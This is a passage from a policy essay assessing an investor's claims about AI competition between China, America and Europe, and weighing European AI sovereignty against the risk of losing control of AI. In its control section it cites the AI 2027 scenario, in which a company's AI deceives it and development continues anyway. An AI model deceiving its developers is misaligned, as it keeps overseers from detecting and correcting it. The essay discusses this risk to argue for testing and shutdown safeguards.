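When Fischer suggested that China was three to five years behind, Westerheide disagreed. He said the Chinese were "ahead of everyone, even the Americans", especially in using AI to run government and industry. He added that China ranks first in research papers and in "quotations" (the transcript's word, which may mean citations).

This is wrong about the best models, which come from American companies. China has the best models that anyone can download, but they are some months behind. America also led when he gave the interview. Air Street Press reported that OpenAI topped most leaderboards in 2025, and Saarland University's *Antonio Krüger zu KI-Infrastruktur* (2025) reports that Krüger, who heads the DFKI, considers the United States far ahead. Krüger thought Europe could still catch up, but only within a year to eighteen months.

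Westerheide may be right about applied use, though he gave no figures for it. Papers and citations are a poor measure of it, because they track the volume of published research, and the leading American companies keep much of their best work secret. His broader claim that two countries dominate has better support. In Table.Media's *Europe needs its own AI ecosystem*, Feiyu Xu, an AI executive who has spoken at Westerheide's conference, said that about 60 per cent of language-model companies were in the United States and over 30 per cent in China.

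He judged China by how well it uses AI, the measure on which it does best, but judged Europe by its models and computing clusters, where it does worst. His argument depends on which measure is used. If use of AI decides the race, Europe can still catch up, even with foreign models, and it is too early to call the race lost. If the best models and the largest clusters decide it, Europe is far behind, but so is China to some extent.

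He also does not want to depend on the country he ranks first. He said he would "never, never, never" use Chinese AI and trusts America only a little more, although AI for Humans lists the Chinese ministry of technology among his clients. This is not necessarily a contradiction, since a person can advise a government without trusting its software.

### Who controls AI, and whether anyone can

Powerful AI can be dangerous because the wrong people control it or because nobody can control it. An American president ordering cloud companies to cut off European customers would be an example of the first danger, since the machines would still do what their owners wanted. Sovereignty is a sensible defence against that, but it does nothing to make AI controllable.

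Westerheide's proposals for European clouds, capital and clusters address foreign control, while the tax and the basic income are meant to share the gains. In the interview he proposed nothing against a loss of control, whereas in 2017 he had at least asked for a do-not-harm principle. Rise of AI's announcement for May 2027 includes "the role of human leadership in an AI-driven world", which could refer to this problem or equally to management advice.

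A faster European build-up might even make a loss of control more likely. A laboratory with a two-year lead can spend six months investigating a model that behaves suspiciously and still be ahead, but one with a two-month lead will be tempted to carry on. Every serious competitor shortens the lead and adds another party that would have to agree to any slowdown and let others verify its compliance. Freie Universität Berlin's *AI 2027* summarises a well-known scenario that contrasts a race for supremacy with an alternative path. In the race version, an American company finds signs that its AI is deceiving it and continues because a Chinese rival is close behind. The scenario is not evidence that this will happen, but the incentive it describes is real.

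A defender of sovereignty could reply that America and China will race whatever Europe does, and that Europe is too far behind to add much pressure. A European government can also inspect or switch off a data centre on its own soil, but not one in Virginia. With its own AI industry, Europe would have more to offer in negotiations over safety, and its governments would have more domestic experts to consult.

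These replies are good, but they don't all fit the same policy. If Europe stays too far behind to affect the race, it will also have little influence on how the leaders build their most dangerous systems, but catching up to gain that influence would make it another competitor. The solution is to distinguish between running AI and building the most capable models. European data centres that run existing models for hospitals and railways would reduce dependence and give inspectors facilities to examine, while adding little to the race. A European laboratory at the frontier would add much more. The distinction is imperfect, since the chips that run models can often train them too.

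Westerheide did not draw this distinction. He wanted European clouds for ordinary companies and supercomputing clusters to keep up with America's. The cloud requirement could even help prevent a loss of control if governments attached conditions to it, such as independent testing of the models and a tested shutdown procedure. Those conditions would cost little compared with forcing Deutsche Bahn to change its software.
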